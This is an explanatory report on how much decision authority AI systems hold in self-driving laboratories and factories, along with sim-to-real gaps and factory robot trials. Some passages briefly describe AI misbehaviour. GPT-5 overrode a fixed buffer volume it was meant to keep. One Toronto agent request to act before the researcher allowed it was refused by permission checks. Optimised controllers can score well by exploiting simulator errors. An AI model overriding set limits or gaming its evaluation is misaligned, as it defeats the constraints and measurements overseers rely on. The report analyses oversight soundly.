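GPT-5 described each plate in a structured file and never commanded the robots directly. A program built with Pydantic, a tool for validating data, rejected any file that broke the rules on layout, controls, available ingredients or volumes. Some designs failed, so the team requested twice as many as it needed.

Two of the 480 plates that passed and ran had fundamental flaws. In one, GPT-5 overrode the fixed volume of a basic buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more than the intended 20 microlitres. The team then added a rule against this. In the other, GPT-5's code divided by a million instead of a thousand when converting nanolitres to microlitres, so the wells received only glucose and ribose from its list of ingredients and made no protein.

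Smith and colleagues cite these two plates as evidence that hallucinations were rare. A rate of 0.4 percent is low, but it excludes the designs that the program rejected and counts only mistakes that someone noticed afterwards. The check covered only whether the robots could run a plate, not whether the plate was worth running. To judge that, the team tried having another language model grade designs in the role of a senior scientist, but top mixtures came from designs with both high and low grades.

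People still did a lot of the work. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the robot protocols, prepared the lysate and the stock solutions, loaded and unloaded the machines, and monitored them remotely. When GPT-5's notes pointed out that repeats of the same mixture varied by more than 40 percent, staff reformulated several solutions, which helped to bring the typical variation down to 17 percent. They also bought the new ingredients and retested the winners by hand. GPT-5 had authority over what went into the wells, within an operating envelope that people had set, and over little else. (Some laboratories do let an AI write the robot's instructions. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Inside AutoLabs*, describes one such system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which still needs an expert in the loop.)

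OpenAI acknowledges that the study covered one protein and one cell-free system, that oxygen and the shape of the container can change the yield, and that the work needed human oversight. When the team tried one of the best mixtures on twelve other proteins, only six reached levels visible in a standard laboratory test. Smith and colleagues call GPT-5's chemical explanations plausible but say they need further experiments. OpenAI and Ginkgo funded the study, and all its authors are current or former employees. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models might well do better.

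### An agent with approved limits in Toronto

Liu and colleagues, at the University of Toronto, gave an AI agent a much smaller job in November 2026, but described its authority far more precisely. The agent, which used Claude Opus 5, helped look for the best way to turn a simple chemical, p-toluidine, into a dye. It proposed 28 wells of reactions, made up of six oxidising systems at four doses each and four controls. Chemists reviewed the proposal, and people then pipetted the whole plate by hand.

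The agent's main task was to decide which well to measure next. The instrument injects a little liquid from a well, separates its components and weighs their molecules. The agent interpreted each result before choosing the next injection, but it never chose a new reaction in response to a result.

Beforehand, the agent drafted limits from the researcher's requirements, and the researcher approved them once. The limits covered the goal, how results were scored, the measurement method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells the agent could use. The researcher also had to turn on a separate switch before the agent could act. After that, the agent did not need approval for each injection, which puts it on the "acts within limits" rung of the ladder. It had no direct connection to the instrument, and software on both the laboratory server and the instrument's computer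 checked every request.

The agent made 465 tool calls during the physical campaign, and the checks refused or deferred 12 of them:

| Reason | Requests |
|---|---|
| The researcher had not yet switched on execution | 1 |
| The experiment already had a campaign | 2 |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 |
| The agent was repeating an identical call | 3 |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 |
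| The queue was full | 1 |

Only one of these was an attempt to use the instrument before the researcher had allowed it. Most of the others had more to do with coordinating use of the instrument. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to exceed its injection limit, so the campaign didn't test those checks. Nobody used the emergency stop either. The checks also don't assess whether an experiment is chemically dangerous.

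In the longest stretch without a message from the researcher, which lasted 8 hours and 27 minutes, the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It also flagged two wells, B2 and C4, as probable failures in transferring the sample. Both lacked a reference chemical that the researchers had added to every well, so recording "no dye" for them would have been a mistake. A simple optimiser lacks this kind of judgement, but a fixed rule about the reference chemical could also have flagged these wells, and the researchers gave the agent such a rule in later simulations.

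Potassium permanganate at the highest dose made the most dye. The best well of every other oxidising system gave less than 9 percent of that result. Liu and colleagues tested each condition in only one well, which makes the details hard to trust. As the dose of permanganate rose, the four wells gave 30, 78, 27 and 100 percent of the best result. Without repeats, nobody can tell whether the chemistry or a pipetting error caused the dip at the third dose.

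The campaign also exposed a weakness in the approval process. About 20 minutes after approving the limits, the researcher asked for a measurement of every well and raised the maximum from 20 injections to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign's record without going through the approval step. It did no harm, since the campaign used exactly 20 injections, but it showed that access to the record was enough to change the limits without approval.

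### Whether the agent chose well

The researcher asked for every well to be measured, so the physical campaign couldn't test how good the agent's choices would be if it could measure only a few. Liu and colleagues therefore ran 23 simulated campaigns, in which a program replaced the instrument and returned the real, archived measurement for each well the agent picked.

When limited to one or two injections, the agent never identified the best well. With four, it succeeded in two campaigns out of three, and with eight or more, it succeeded every time. It typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection.

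The comparison was with a random order, in which the best well is equally likely to come first, second or in any other place up to 28th. Its average position is:

(1 + 2 + … + 28) / 28 = (28 × 29 / 2) / 28 = (28 + 1) / 2 = 14.5

The agent therefore saved about seven and a half injections, which at 15 minutes each would have taken nearly two hours of instrument time. Its reasoning took 10 to 24 minutes per campaign.

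However, random order is a weak baseline. The agent knew which oxidiser and dose each well contained, and a person with the same information would have reached the best well on this plate within six injections by simply measuring the highest dose of each oxidiser first. That strategy would do worse on a plate where a middle dose was best, but it shows that the comparison with chance establishes little. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the agent with fixed schedules or Bayesian optimisation.

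The size of the budget also changed how the agent searched. In the one campaign with 28 injections, enough for the whole plate, it worked through the wells in order and reached the best one only at the 21st. This was a reasonable way to test every well but a slow way to find the best one. A limit that looks like a safety setting can therefore also affect the quality of the AI's decisions.

### When the laboratory is wrong about what it made

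A self-driving laboratory can choose sensible experiments and still misinterpret the results. The best-known dispute about this concerns A-Lab, which makes inorganic powders at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how it worked. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed which powders to combine and at what temperature to heat them. Robots mixed the powders, heated them in furnaces and measured the products. If a recipe gave too little of the target material, another algorithm used the results to propose a better recipe.

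According to Chemistry World (2024), the team originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. The claim depended on X-ray diffraction, in which X-rays scatter off a powder and produce a pattern of peaks determined by how its atoms are arranged. A-Lab's software inferred what each powder contained by comparing its pattern with those of possible compounds, and the results also guided later recipes.

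Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections soon after publication. He then worked with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others on a full critique, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). They concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials and that its automated analysis of the X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

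Much of the argument was about disorder in crystals. If iron and chromium atoms share one set of positions in a crystal, they can alternate in a fixed pattern, which makes the crystal ordered, or occupy the positions at random, which makes it disordered. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disorder is difficult to calculate. An ordered version of a known disordered compound could therefore look like a new compound. Chemists may not be able to tell the two apart with X-rays, especially when the metals have similar numbers of electrons. Leeman and colleagues judged that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds.

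They also criticised the standard of proof. Showing that a new compound fits the pattern isn't enough, because a mixture of familiar ones might fit just as well. Someone has to try to explain the result with known materials first.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data, which he argued confirmed the compounds. According to Chemistry World, he accepted that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve.

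In January 2026, Nature published an *Author Correction* in which Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand. This confirmed 36 of the 40 remaining successes and left four inconclusive, so the official result is now 36 out of 57 targets. In the paper's title, *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, "novel materials" was changed to "inorganic materials".

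In the correction, Szymanski and colleagues concede the critics' point about novelty, but not their view that A-Lab had misidentified most of its products. Part of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as success, since the team accepts a partly disordered version of a target. For the reanalysis, the team checked whether known compounds could explain each pattern instead, the kind of test the critics had asked for, and reviewers examined the work. A-Lab clearly made many of the powders it set out to make, but it did not discover 41 materials, and it took people more than two years to settle the official count.

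In the corrected figures, 30 of the 36 successes came from the initial recipes, which were based on published work. The algorithm that chose later recipes by learning from A-Lab's own failures improved the yield of nine targets, including six that the initial recipes had failed to produce at all.

The Toronto researchers took more care to identify their product. After the campaign, they synthesised the dye separately and confirmed that it gave the same signals as the product in the wells. Three chemists also reviewed the agent's interpretation. This extra work is reasonable for one dye but would be much harder to repeat for dozens of compounds in 17 days.

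An automated laboratory can also have an incorrect record of what its robots did. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes a test at Google in which a robot had to dilute coloured dyes to half strength at each of eleven steps. For three of the four dyes, each step diluted the liquid only 1.4 to 1.5 times. Eleven steps at 1.45 give a total dilution of about 60 times, instead of the intended 2,048.

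The agent noticed the discrepancy and suggested that the robot had not mixed the liquid enough. A person then watched the video and saw that the pipette tips were working at the bottom of the wells, where dense dye had settled, so they carried too much of it into the next well. Some tips were also pressing against the floor, which partly blocked them. The agent revised the procedure to keep the tips 1.5 millimetres above the floor and to mix the liquid from bottom to top, and the average dilution at each step rose to between 1.92 and 1.99. The agent could spot the original error because the right answer was already known to be 2. In most real experiments, the right answer is not known in advance.

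## Which factory decisions AI makes today

Some factory decisions are easier to delegate to AI than the interpretation of an experiment, because a factory can check its product against a specification. AI has the most authority over narrow decisions, such as whether a circuit board passes visual inspection or how far to open a valve. Language-model agents that use data from more of the factory mostly give advice. Nearly all the published results come from companies that sell or use these systems.

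### Inspecting products

The Siemens electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany, has about 1,000 employees and makes drives and other power electronics. Cameras there check printed circuit boards, and software decides without human approval whether each board passes. This puts the software on the "acts within limits" rung of the ladder, although each decision is very small.

The boards change often, and the software has to learn what each new design should look like. Siemens reported in October 2026 that preparing an inspection used to take several weeks because engineers needed physical prototypes to train the software. Siemens and the chip maker NVIDIA now use AI to generate realistic pictures of a board from its digital twin, including faulty versions, so training can start before the first board is built.

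Siemens says the picture generator cuts engineering effort by up to 85 percent, but doesn't explain what it compared. According to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Siemens und Nvidia wollen Fabriken automatischer machen*, teaching the system by hand took several hours each time and stopped production. The two accounts may refer to different jobs, such as introducing a new product and changing the configuration of an old one. Either way, the picture generator saves engineers time and makes no decisions about production.

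GE Appliances uses AI in a similar supporting role. At its cooking-appliance plant in LaFayette, Georgia, camera systems on the assembly lines detect errors (Hsu, 2026, *'It can outthink me'*). Detecting a badly assembled oven is a much smaller job than deciding how to repair it or finding out why the error keeps happening.

Published accuracy figures for inspection can be hard to interpret. NVIDIA reports that a system built for the computer-cooling company Cooler Master has a defect recall of 99.6 percent, which means it would miss about 4 of every 1,000 faulty parts. Recall doesn't measure how many good parts the system rejects, so a system that rejected every part would have a recall of 100 percent.

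NVIDIA also offers tools that let an agent find weaknesses in an inspection model, generate new training images, retrain the model and put it back into production. An agent with that authority would indirectly decide what counts as a defect.

### Planning production at Erlangen

Production planning involves broader decisions. Suppose a customer of the Erlangen factory urgently needs 500 drives. A planner has to find a line with spare capacity, check the stock of components, and decide which other orders can wait. The factory makes more than a thousand different products a year, so the lines often have to be set up again, which takes time.

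In January 2026 Siemens and NVIDIA announced that Erlangen would be the first of several fully AI-driven factories. An "AI Brain" would continuously analyse the factory's digital twin, test improvements there, and turn the successful ones into changes on the shop floor. The planning system the companies presented in October does part of this.

When an order arrives, AI agents run simulations that balance costs, existing orders, supplies and line set-ups. NVIDIA (2026) says that planners no longer have to query each system by hand. The agents then produce several possible plans and show how each would affect the factory's performance targets. Before anyone carries out a plan, the system tries it in a digital twin of the whole factory. (How far such a test can be trusted depends on how closely the twin matches the real plant.)

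A person settles the final plan in dialogue with the agents, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung and Леви (2026), whose article in the Russian newspaper Kommersant is titled *«Окончательное решение остается за человеком»* ("The final decision stays with a person"). The planning agent is therefore on the "advises" rung, or on "acts after approval" if the planner's acceptance also sends the plan to the production lines. Siemens doesn't say whether it does.

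The agent may still have more influence than its rung suggests, because a planner who chooses among four plans sees only the ones the agent generated. If a fifth plan would have avoided delaying an important customer's order, the planner might never find out, and would be even less likely to after a few years of relying on the agent.

Siemens says the planning system can cut costs by up to 20 percent, but doesn't specify which costs or how often it reaches that figure. Cedrik Neike, a member of its managing board, told reporters that companies could previously automate 30 or 40 percent of a factory and could reach 70 or 80 percent with AI. It isn't clear what these percentages measure. Siemens' *Bringing AI to the physical world* lists digital twins that optimise production "without human intervention" as something the two companies are still working toward.

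### Tracing a faulty circuit board

NVIDIA's Factory Operations Blueprint is a reference design for a "factory manager" agent that assigns work to more specialised agents. NVIDIA announced it in June 2026 and published a worked example in November, in which the agents deal with one faulty circuit board. The steps below follow a summary that NVIDIA's own language model wrote for the example. The last column gives the likely consequence of a mistake.

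| Step | What the agents decide | What a mistake could cost |
|---|---|---|
| An inspection camera raises an alert, and an agent examines the board again | Whether the fault is real | A faulty board continues down the line, or a good one goes for repair |
| An agent sends a robot to collect the board | Which robot takes it to the repair station | A delay |
| An agent searches the machine data for unusual patterns | What probably caused the fault | The real cause goes on producing faulty boards |
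| The system writes a report with its evidence | Which correction to recommend | Engineers adjust a machine that was working properly |

The blueprint sets no fixed level of autonomy, because developers at each factory define which of these decisions need an operator's review. One owner could require approval before a robot moves, while another could read the report after the whole sequence has run. In the example, the sequence ends with a recommended correction, so a person would still decide whether to change the production process.

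The example shows how the parts work together, but isn't evidence of how well they work in a factory. NVIDIA demonstrated the transport agent with Isaac Sim, its robot simulator. Some evidence about the diagnosis step comes from the circuit-board maker Kinsus. According to NVIDIA's *pegatron scales factory operations with visual ai digital twins*, an AI agent there raised the accuracy of defect analysis from 76 to nearly 95 percent and cut the time it takes from days to almost nothing. If that accuracy holds in daily use, about one analysis in twenty is still wrong, so an engineer has good reason to read the report before adjusting a machine.

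Four Taiwanese manufacturers were the first to use the blueprint. Foxconn, the largest electronics manufacturer in the world, is building a system that advises plant managers by giving them answers and action plans in ordinary language. Foxconn expects it to cut the time needed to find the cause of a problem by 80 percent. Pegatron's agent is meant to coordinate robots, inspection and the transport of materials. Pegatron estimates that better use of its robots will let it do without some standby equipment. Wistron is building agents that analyse its circuit-board lines. Advantech has given agents direct control of some equipment, though only for energy use.

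### Lines without workers

Some Chinese factories have removed most or all of the workers from their production lines, but this does not necessarily mean that AI makes the decisions. *Smart manufacturing brings about AI-native factories in China* (闫, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, describes an air-conditioner plant that the electronics company TCL runs in Guangzhou. A unit leaves the plant's "unmanned assembly line" every seven seconds. The site has 32,000 sensors and can run more than 2,000 AI agents at once.

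These agents mainly help with inspection. Infrared sensors check for refrigerant leaks, and special lighting helps the system find tiny visible flaws. AI also distributes power from the site's solar panels and batteries. The report gives no examples of an AI rearranging production or deciding how to deal with a broken machine. It also omits how many people still work at the site and what they do.

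One line making a unit every seven seconds, day and night, would produce about 4.5 million units a year, but the whole site, with ten production lines, expects to make about 4 million in 2026. Either the seven-second figure describes the site's total output, or the lines spend much of their time running more slowly or stopped.

According to the same report, TCL's rival Gree automated 80 percent of a 480-metre line for outdoor air-conditioning units, and the workforce fell from more than 70 people to 20. More than a quarter of the workers remained, but the report doesn't describe their jobs.

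In other plants, the people have moved to a control room. 人民網's *「ダークファクトリー」を訪ねて AIが支える中国の24時間連続スマート製造* (2026), from the Japanese edition of the People's Daily website, describes a "dark factory" at a mining company owned by the steelmaker Ansteel. Two large mills grind ore while robots inspect and clean on an almost empty floor, but employees control the entire process from an operations centre two kilometres away.

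The article also covers Shenyang Machine Tool, where driverless vehicles carry parts to more than ten large machining centres at night. Previously, a worker there could look after at most two machines. The only AI decision the article describes is raising an alarm when it detects a fire or someone smoking. The machines run on an automated production line, and nothing in the article suggests that an AI decides what they make.

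Xpeng, a Chinese carmaker, has started automated production of its IRON humanoid robots, according to Electrical Technology's *China Builds First Factory Where Robots Build More Robots* (2026). The machines that assemble them may be running only fixed programs. The claim doesn't establish how many people work in the plant or who decides what to do when a part doesn't fit.

### Controllers that act directly

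For years, small AI models that each learned one job have directly controlled some continuous processes. In early 2022, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let an AI control part of a chemical plant in Japan for 35 days. It operated valves on a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Operators had adjusted these valves by hand because conventional controllers couldn't maintain the product's quality and the right liquid level while making good use of waste heat.

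Yokogawa's AI controller used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, gets a score for the results, and gradually learns to favour actions that score higher. The plant's new owner, ENEOS Materials, adopted the controller for regular use in 2023, after it had run for about a year. Yokogawa and its customer reported these results themselves.

Google DeepMind's system for cooling data centres moved up the ladder in stages. At first it recommended settings and operators carried them out. By 2018 it controlled the cooling equipment directly, partly because following the recommendations took operators too much effort. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how much energy each possible action would use. In simplified form, the rule was:

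choose the action a with the lowest predicted energy use E(s, a), provided that a keeps every safety limit

The AI chose pump settings based on the cooling system's current state, as measured by its sensors. For example, if three settings would have used 410, 395 and 380 kilowatts, but the third would have let the servers get too warm, the AI would have picked the second. The local control system then checked the command again before carrying it out, and operators could take back control at any time. This is the "acts within limits" rung, with a human on the loop.

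These controllers were easier to trust than a general agent, partly because their outputs were limited. A controller for two valves can only produce two numbers, and engineers can restrict both before they reach the equipment, whereas an agent that calls tools might send a command nobody anticipated. The controllers also had goals that sensors could measure continuously, such as energy use or liquid level, so engineers could soon see whether performance had deteriorated. There is no such measure of how well an agent handles a rush order.

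Small models are also easier to test. Engineers can run a valve controller through thousands of combinations of temperature and flow, and compare it directly with the operators or the controller it would replace. A general agent also receives text, and nobody can list every message, maintenance note or misleading instruction it might read. Finally, a small model can answer quickly and at predictable intervals, and the old controller can take over if the model fails.

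Such a controller's narrowness makes it easy to test but also limits what it can do. If an operator reports by radio that a pipe is leaking, the valve controller cannot receive the message. A language model could interpret the message and connect it with an odd pressure reading.

General agents are beginning to get direct control of low-risk equipment. Advantech uses a factory manager agent in its own plants to manage energy use, with specialised agents for lighting and for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. NVIDIA says the system does this autonomously, which probably means it has the same level of autonomy as DeepMind's system, although the published description doesn't give its limits. A bad decision would usually leave a room too warm or too dark, and someone could correct it. Advantech projects that it will save 10 percent of its energy.

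### Language models and fault recovery

A language model's main advantage over a narrow controller should be in unusual situations, such as recovering from a fault. Vyas and Mercangöz at Imperial College London tested a simplified form of this in *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (2025). They represented a plant as a finite state machine, which is a map of states and the permitted moves between them. In the paint factory, the states might include "overheating", "steam off", "cooling" and "normal". A safe recovery is a route from the faulty state to the normal one that uses only permitted moves.

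The researchers generated random maps with 4 to 25 states and up to 300 permitted moves. One agent proposed a route, a second followed it on the map, and a third checked for forbidden moves. If the route failed, a fourth agent explained the mistake and asked for another attempt, up to five times. The table gives averages over the ten sizes of map, with 20 maps of each size. (The abstract gives a total of 180 maps, although ten sets of 20 would make 200.)

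| Model | Valid route at the first attempt | Valid route within five corrections |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93% | 100% |
| GPT-4o mini | 84% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2, a small open model | 53% | 61% |

The check made a large difference for the two OpenAI models, which always found a valid route with it, usually in less than four seconds. Without it, GPT-4o would have tried a forbidden move on about one map in fourteen. Llama often proposed routes that had already failed, although it had been told to avoid them.

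The test was also much easier than handling a real fault. The models received a complete and correct map, and ordinary route-finding programs solve that problem perfectly. In a plant, much of the work is finding out what state the equipment is in, and a dirty probe may be giving false readings. Vyas and Mercangöz acknowledge that they didn't use real plant data, alarms or interlocks. The perfect score shows that a language model with a reliable checker can follow a known recovery procedure, but not that it can diagnose a fault.

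In their second experiment, Vyas and Mercangöz put GPT-3.5 in the fast loop, where it had to keep the average temperature of two small heaters at a target while a fan cooled one of them. A conventional PID controller did the same job for comparison. On the real heaters, the average error was 1.03 degrees for the model and 0.76 for the PID controller. In simulation, it was 0.62 and 0.21. The model's error was about a third larger on the real heaters and about three times as large in simulation, though the researchers call the performance similar.

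Part of the problem was that the model took 34 seconds on average, and once 73, to choose a setting for the real heaters. The heaters kept running on the previous command, so the temperature had changed by the time the model answered. In simulation, the researchers could pause the heaters while the model worked. The models also made physics mistakes. They sometimes ignored heat loss or gave both heaters equal power although one was already hotter, and one forecast was 3.3 degrees too high after only 30 seconds.

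GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are several generations old, and current models would probably make far fewer of these mistakes. A PID controller would still suit this job better. Vyas and Mercangöz suggest starting with agents that advise operators on faults and set-point changes. In their design, a cautious preset program or a human operator takes over if the agent can't find a valid action within a fixed number of attempts.

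### Coordination as the next work to automate

Zhang (2026) argues in *Agent Manufacturing* that the work of coordinating people and machines, such as planning a rush order or tracing a fault, is beginning to shift to AI. Earlier automation took over physical effort and routine decisions, but people still had to interpret what customers wanted, assign work, find the causes of problems, and settle conflicts between cost, quality and delivery. Older software couldn't do these tasks because engineers had to define the possible choices in advance. Language models can work with goals and problems that nobody has put into a fixed format.

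Zhang thinks the pressure to automate coordination is growing because factories make more varieties of product in smaller batches. Each change of product requires new decisions about machines, materials and deadlines, so factories make more decisions per item. Erlangen is a good example because it has frequent changeovers.

A factory counts as "agent manufacturing" in Zhang's sense only if it is coordinated mainly by AI agents' reasoning. The agents must be able to accept goals in open-ended language, make long plans, use tools and machines, negotiate with one another, and remember earlier work. People must also be able to override and audit them. Erlangen doesn't meet this definition on the published evidence, because a person still makes the final decision on the plan. The faulty-board example comes closer in its design, but it is not a working factory.

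Zhang accepts that the change is at an early stage, and cites a survey of AI agents in industrial automation which found that only 9.1 percent of the systems had deployment-oriented evidence. Most were designed to assist users or to monitor or optimise a process. The cases in which AI had the most direct authority also fit the thesis poorly, because the controllers at the Japanese chemical plant and in Google's data centres took over regulating equipment while people continued to coordinate the work around them.

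The reason may lie in Zhang's distinction between "thin" and "thick" autonomy. With thin autonomy, software chooses among options that its designers fixed in advance, so they can make it safer by restricting those options. With thick autonomy, an agent can also change how the work is organised, for example by inventing a way around a broken tool. That flexibility makes language models useful for coordination, but designers can no longer rely on restricting a fixed list of options as a safeguard. Zhang says it is unsolved how much reasoning to give the agent and how much to leave to conventional software. However capable the AI becomes, Zhang would have people set the factory's goals and audit the results, so that someone remains accountable for them.

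## Why a plan that works in simulation can fail on the machine

An AI can test a plan in simulation before anyone risks equipment on it, as the planning agents at Erlangen do. But every simulation simplifies the real system, so a plan or controller can perform worse on physical equipment than it did in simulation. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap.

Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, measure this loss for a controller π as:

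performance gap = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

A controller's average score can be lower on the real machine than in simulation. If a robot arm seats a gear in 95 of 100 simulated attempts and 70 of 100 real ones, the gap is 25 percentage points. A simulation can differ from reality in many ways without causing such a loss, because a good controller tolerates some differences.

### Where the simulation and the machine differ

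A simulation needs numbers for properties such as friction, weight and heat loss. Some are hard to measure, and some change over time. If the simulated friction is too high, a box that stops at the end of a simulated chute will slide off the real one.

Other errors come from effects that the simulation leaves out. Physical contact is especially hard to simulate because real surfaces deform, stick and slip. To save computing time, simulators often treat contact as happening at a few points, so a simulated gripper may hold a part that a real one would drop. Most robot simulators also assume that objects are rigid, so they model a plastic bag poorly. They usually omit wear, which loosens a robot's gears until its hand stops slightly off target. A simulation can also leave out contamination, such as a film of resin on the wall of the paint factory's tank, which would slow the flow of heat. Similar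 overlooked effects caused the errors in the dye dilutions at Google.

Simulated sensor readings often contain simple random noise, which averages out over many readings. Real sensor errors can depend on temperature or drift in one direction for months, and averaging doesn't remove them. A sensor also measures only part of the process. The tank's probe gives the temperature at one spot, and the resin elsewhere may be hotter.

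Real equipment also responds late. Motors need time to build up force, networks delay or lose messages, and manufacturers put filters in their motor controllers that customers often can't inspect. On a belt moving at one metre per second, a gripper that closes 50 milliseconds late misses its part by five centimetres. Safety equipment can also make the real machine behave differently from the simulation. If only the real arm has a virtual wall, it may stop halfway through a movement, in a position the plan doesn't cover.

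Optimisation makes all these errors more harmful, because a search for the best-scoring plan also favours plans that the simulation overrates. Suppose 100 production schedules would each take ten hours, and the twin's estimates are off by random amounts, typically 20 minutes. The best-looking schedule will seem to take about 9 hours 10 minutes but will still take ten hours. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that robot controllers can also score well by exploiting a simulator's mistakes. A simulator that checks for collisions only at intervals, for example, may let a fast-moving part pass through a thin wall.

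### A 4 percent error in heat loss

Suppose an AI plans the steam supply for the paint factory's tank. A hotter batch finishes sooner, but the resin must not exceed 75 °C. Once the temperature settles, the steam supplies as much heat as the tank loses:

T = T_room + P / k

P is the heat from the steam in kilowatts, and k is the heat the tank loses for each degree above room temperature. The simulation uses a room temperature of 20 °C and a k of 0.50 kilowatts per degree. The AI therefore chooses 27.5 kilowatts, which takes the simulated tank exactly to the limit:

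20 + 27.5 / 0.50 = 75 °C

The factory has since improved the tank's insulation, and the true k is 0.48, which is 4 percent lower. The real tank settles at:

20 + 27.5 / 0.48 = 77.3 °C

The optimiser left no margin, so a small error has put the resin 2.3 degrees over its limit. If the resin also gave off heat as it reacted, and reacted faster when hotter, the temperature could keep climbing.

### Narrowing the gap

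The simplest remedy is calibration. An engineer can run the tank at a steady 27.5 kilowatts, measure 77.3 °C and calculate that k is 0.48. But the same reading could mean that the valve lets through more steam than its setting indicates, and one run can't show which explanation is right. Calibration also can't fix a model of the wrong kind, since no friction value makes a simulated rigid object behave like a bag. Researchers sometimes train a second model to predict and correct the simulator's errors, which requires measurements from the real equipment.

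Another approach is to vary the simulation at random, so that a controller has to work under many conditions. Here the AI might have to keep the tank below 75 °C for every k between 0.45 and 0.55. It could then use at most 24.75 kilowatts, and the real tank would settle at a safe 71.6 °C, but the batch would take longer. The method also covers only the variations that someone thought to include. Varying k, for example, doesn't protect against a faulty probe.

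Training on data from the real machine includes effects that the simulation omits, but collecting the data takes time and wears out equipment. Owners also will not repeatedly overheat a reactor to provide examples. Aljalbout and colleagues describe methods that combine a limited amount of real data with simulated data.

Feedback often works better than a more accurate model. If the AI had set a temperature of 75 °C instead of a fixed steam supply, the PLC would have closed the valve slightly and compensated for the error in k without anyone knowing about it. But this requires an accurate, timely measurement, and feedback can't undo some failures, such as a dropped glass vial.

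Since plants age, engineers also have to keep re-fitting their digital twins. One test is to replay recorded commands from the real plant in the twin and compare the results:

replay error = average of (state in the twin − state in the plant)²

A rising error suggests that the twin no longer matches the plant. But a twin can match the plant's sensors and still be wrong. If resin on the probe makes it read 75 °C when the tank is at 77.3 °C, re-fitting the twin gives k = 27.5 / 55 = 0.50. The twin then agrees with the probe, but the tank is still over its limit. A second, independent thermometer or a manual check would expose the mistake.

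A twin used to choose among schedules also has to rank them correctly. A twin that overestimates every schedule's duration by 10 percent still identifies the shortest, but one that is right on average may not if its errors differ from schedule to schedule. Aljalbout and colleagues recommend checking how strongly simulated scores correlate with real ones across several controllers, and a factory could do the same with past schedules.

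### Models that turn camera images into movements

The gap between simulation and reality is usually wider for handling objects than for heating a tank, because handling consists largely of contact, which is harder to simulate. Robot makers increasingly use vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

*Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) describes the usual design. One part of the model processes the images and the instruction, and a second part produces a "chunk" of 10 to 50 future movements, refining it in about 5 to 10 steps. Faster controllers turn the movements into motor commands, much as the PLC adjusts the valve after an AI changes the set point. After the robot carries out the chunk, the model computes another from new images. A model called π0 computes a new chunk about every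 half second. If a part slips just after a chunk begins, the robot may not react until the next one.

Training usually starts with a model that has already learned from images and text. Developers then add demonstrations, often recorded while a person steers a robot remotely. Each record pairs camera images with the person's actions, and training adjusts the model until it produces similar movements. Further demonstrations prepare it for a particular job. Skilled people make few mistakes, so their demonstrations show few recoveries, and developers also have to record recoveries from failure or let the robot practise. Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0, found that practice more than doubled a later model's output on some of the hardest tasks and could at least halve its failures.

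For *GEN-1*, published in April 2026, Generalist first trained a base model on half a million hours of data, mostly from devices worn by people doing ordinary activities. None of that data came from robots, and each new task then needed only about an hour of robot data. Developers can also train robots in simulation. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise* that researchers now use simulation for delicate work such as aligning gears and connecting cables.

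General language models, which control robots by writing code, are improving even faster. They hold the top two places in the 23 November index of robot-control benchmarks in Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every model built specifically for robots. On the hardest tasks of one benchmark with real robots, the best language model still finishes one in ten, and each success takes about 30 minutes and $115 in model costs. Playground projects that within a year this could rise to nine in ten if progress continues at the pace seen since September, or to about one in four at the slower pace of the past two years. Three months is a short period for judging which forecast is more likely.

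### Two robot trials at Erlangen

Siemens has tested robots on two jobs at its Erlangen electronics factory. One was a two-week trial, reported in January 2026, in which the robot HMND 01 took crates from a stack, carried them to a conveyor and placed them where workers could collect them. The robot, made by the British company Humanoid, has a human-like upper body on wheels. Siemens says it moved 60 crates an hour, ran for more than eight hours a day, succeeded in over 90 percent of its pick-and-place attempts and met every target. A 90 percent success rate would mean about six failures an hour. ChemXplore's *Siemens tests Humanoid HMND 01 powered by NVIDIA physical AI* credits simulation with shortening the prototype's development from 18–24 months to seven.

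The second job was packing small plastic bags. In *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task*, Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) used two ordinary robot arms and a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. The robot had to take one transparent bag, containing a manual and a cable, from a pile and fit it into a box beside the product. If anything stuck out, the box would not close.

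The team first practised in a mock-up and then spent about two weeks in the factory. They began with easy arrangements of bags and added clutter once the model succeeded at least 70 percent of the time. They collected 2,535 demonstrations on site, totalling about ten hours, and 242 of these showed recoveries from mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues don't state the final success rate, but they write that it "did not meet expectations". Their percentages for each type of failure would fit 13 failures in each of two 30-bag trials, which suggests the robot succeeded a little over half the time. In 65 percent of the failures, some of the bag's contents ended up on top of the product. In 23 percent, the robot picked up more than one bag. Many failures happened because the cameras had a poor view of the bags.

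The crates were rigid and easy to see, while the bags were soft, transparent and tangled. The two trials also used different robots and software, so comparing them can't show exactly how much the material mattered. But they show that success at one job in a factory is weak evidence of success at another job in the same building.

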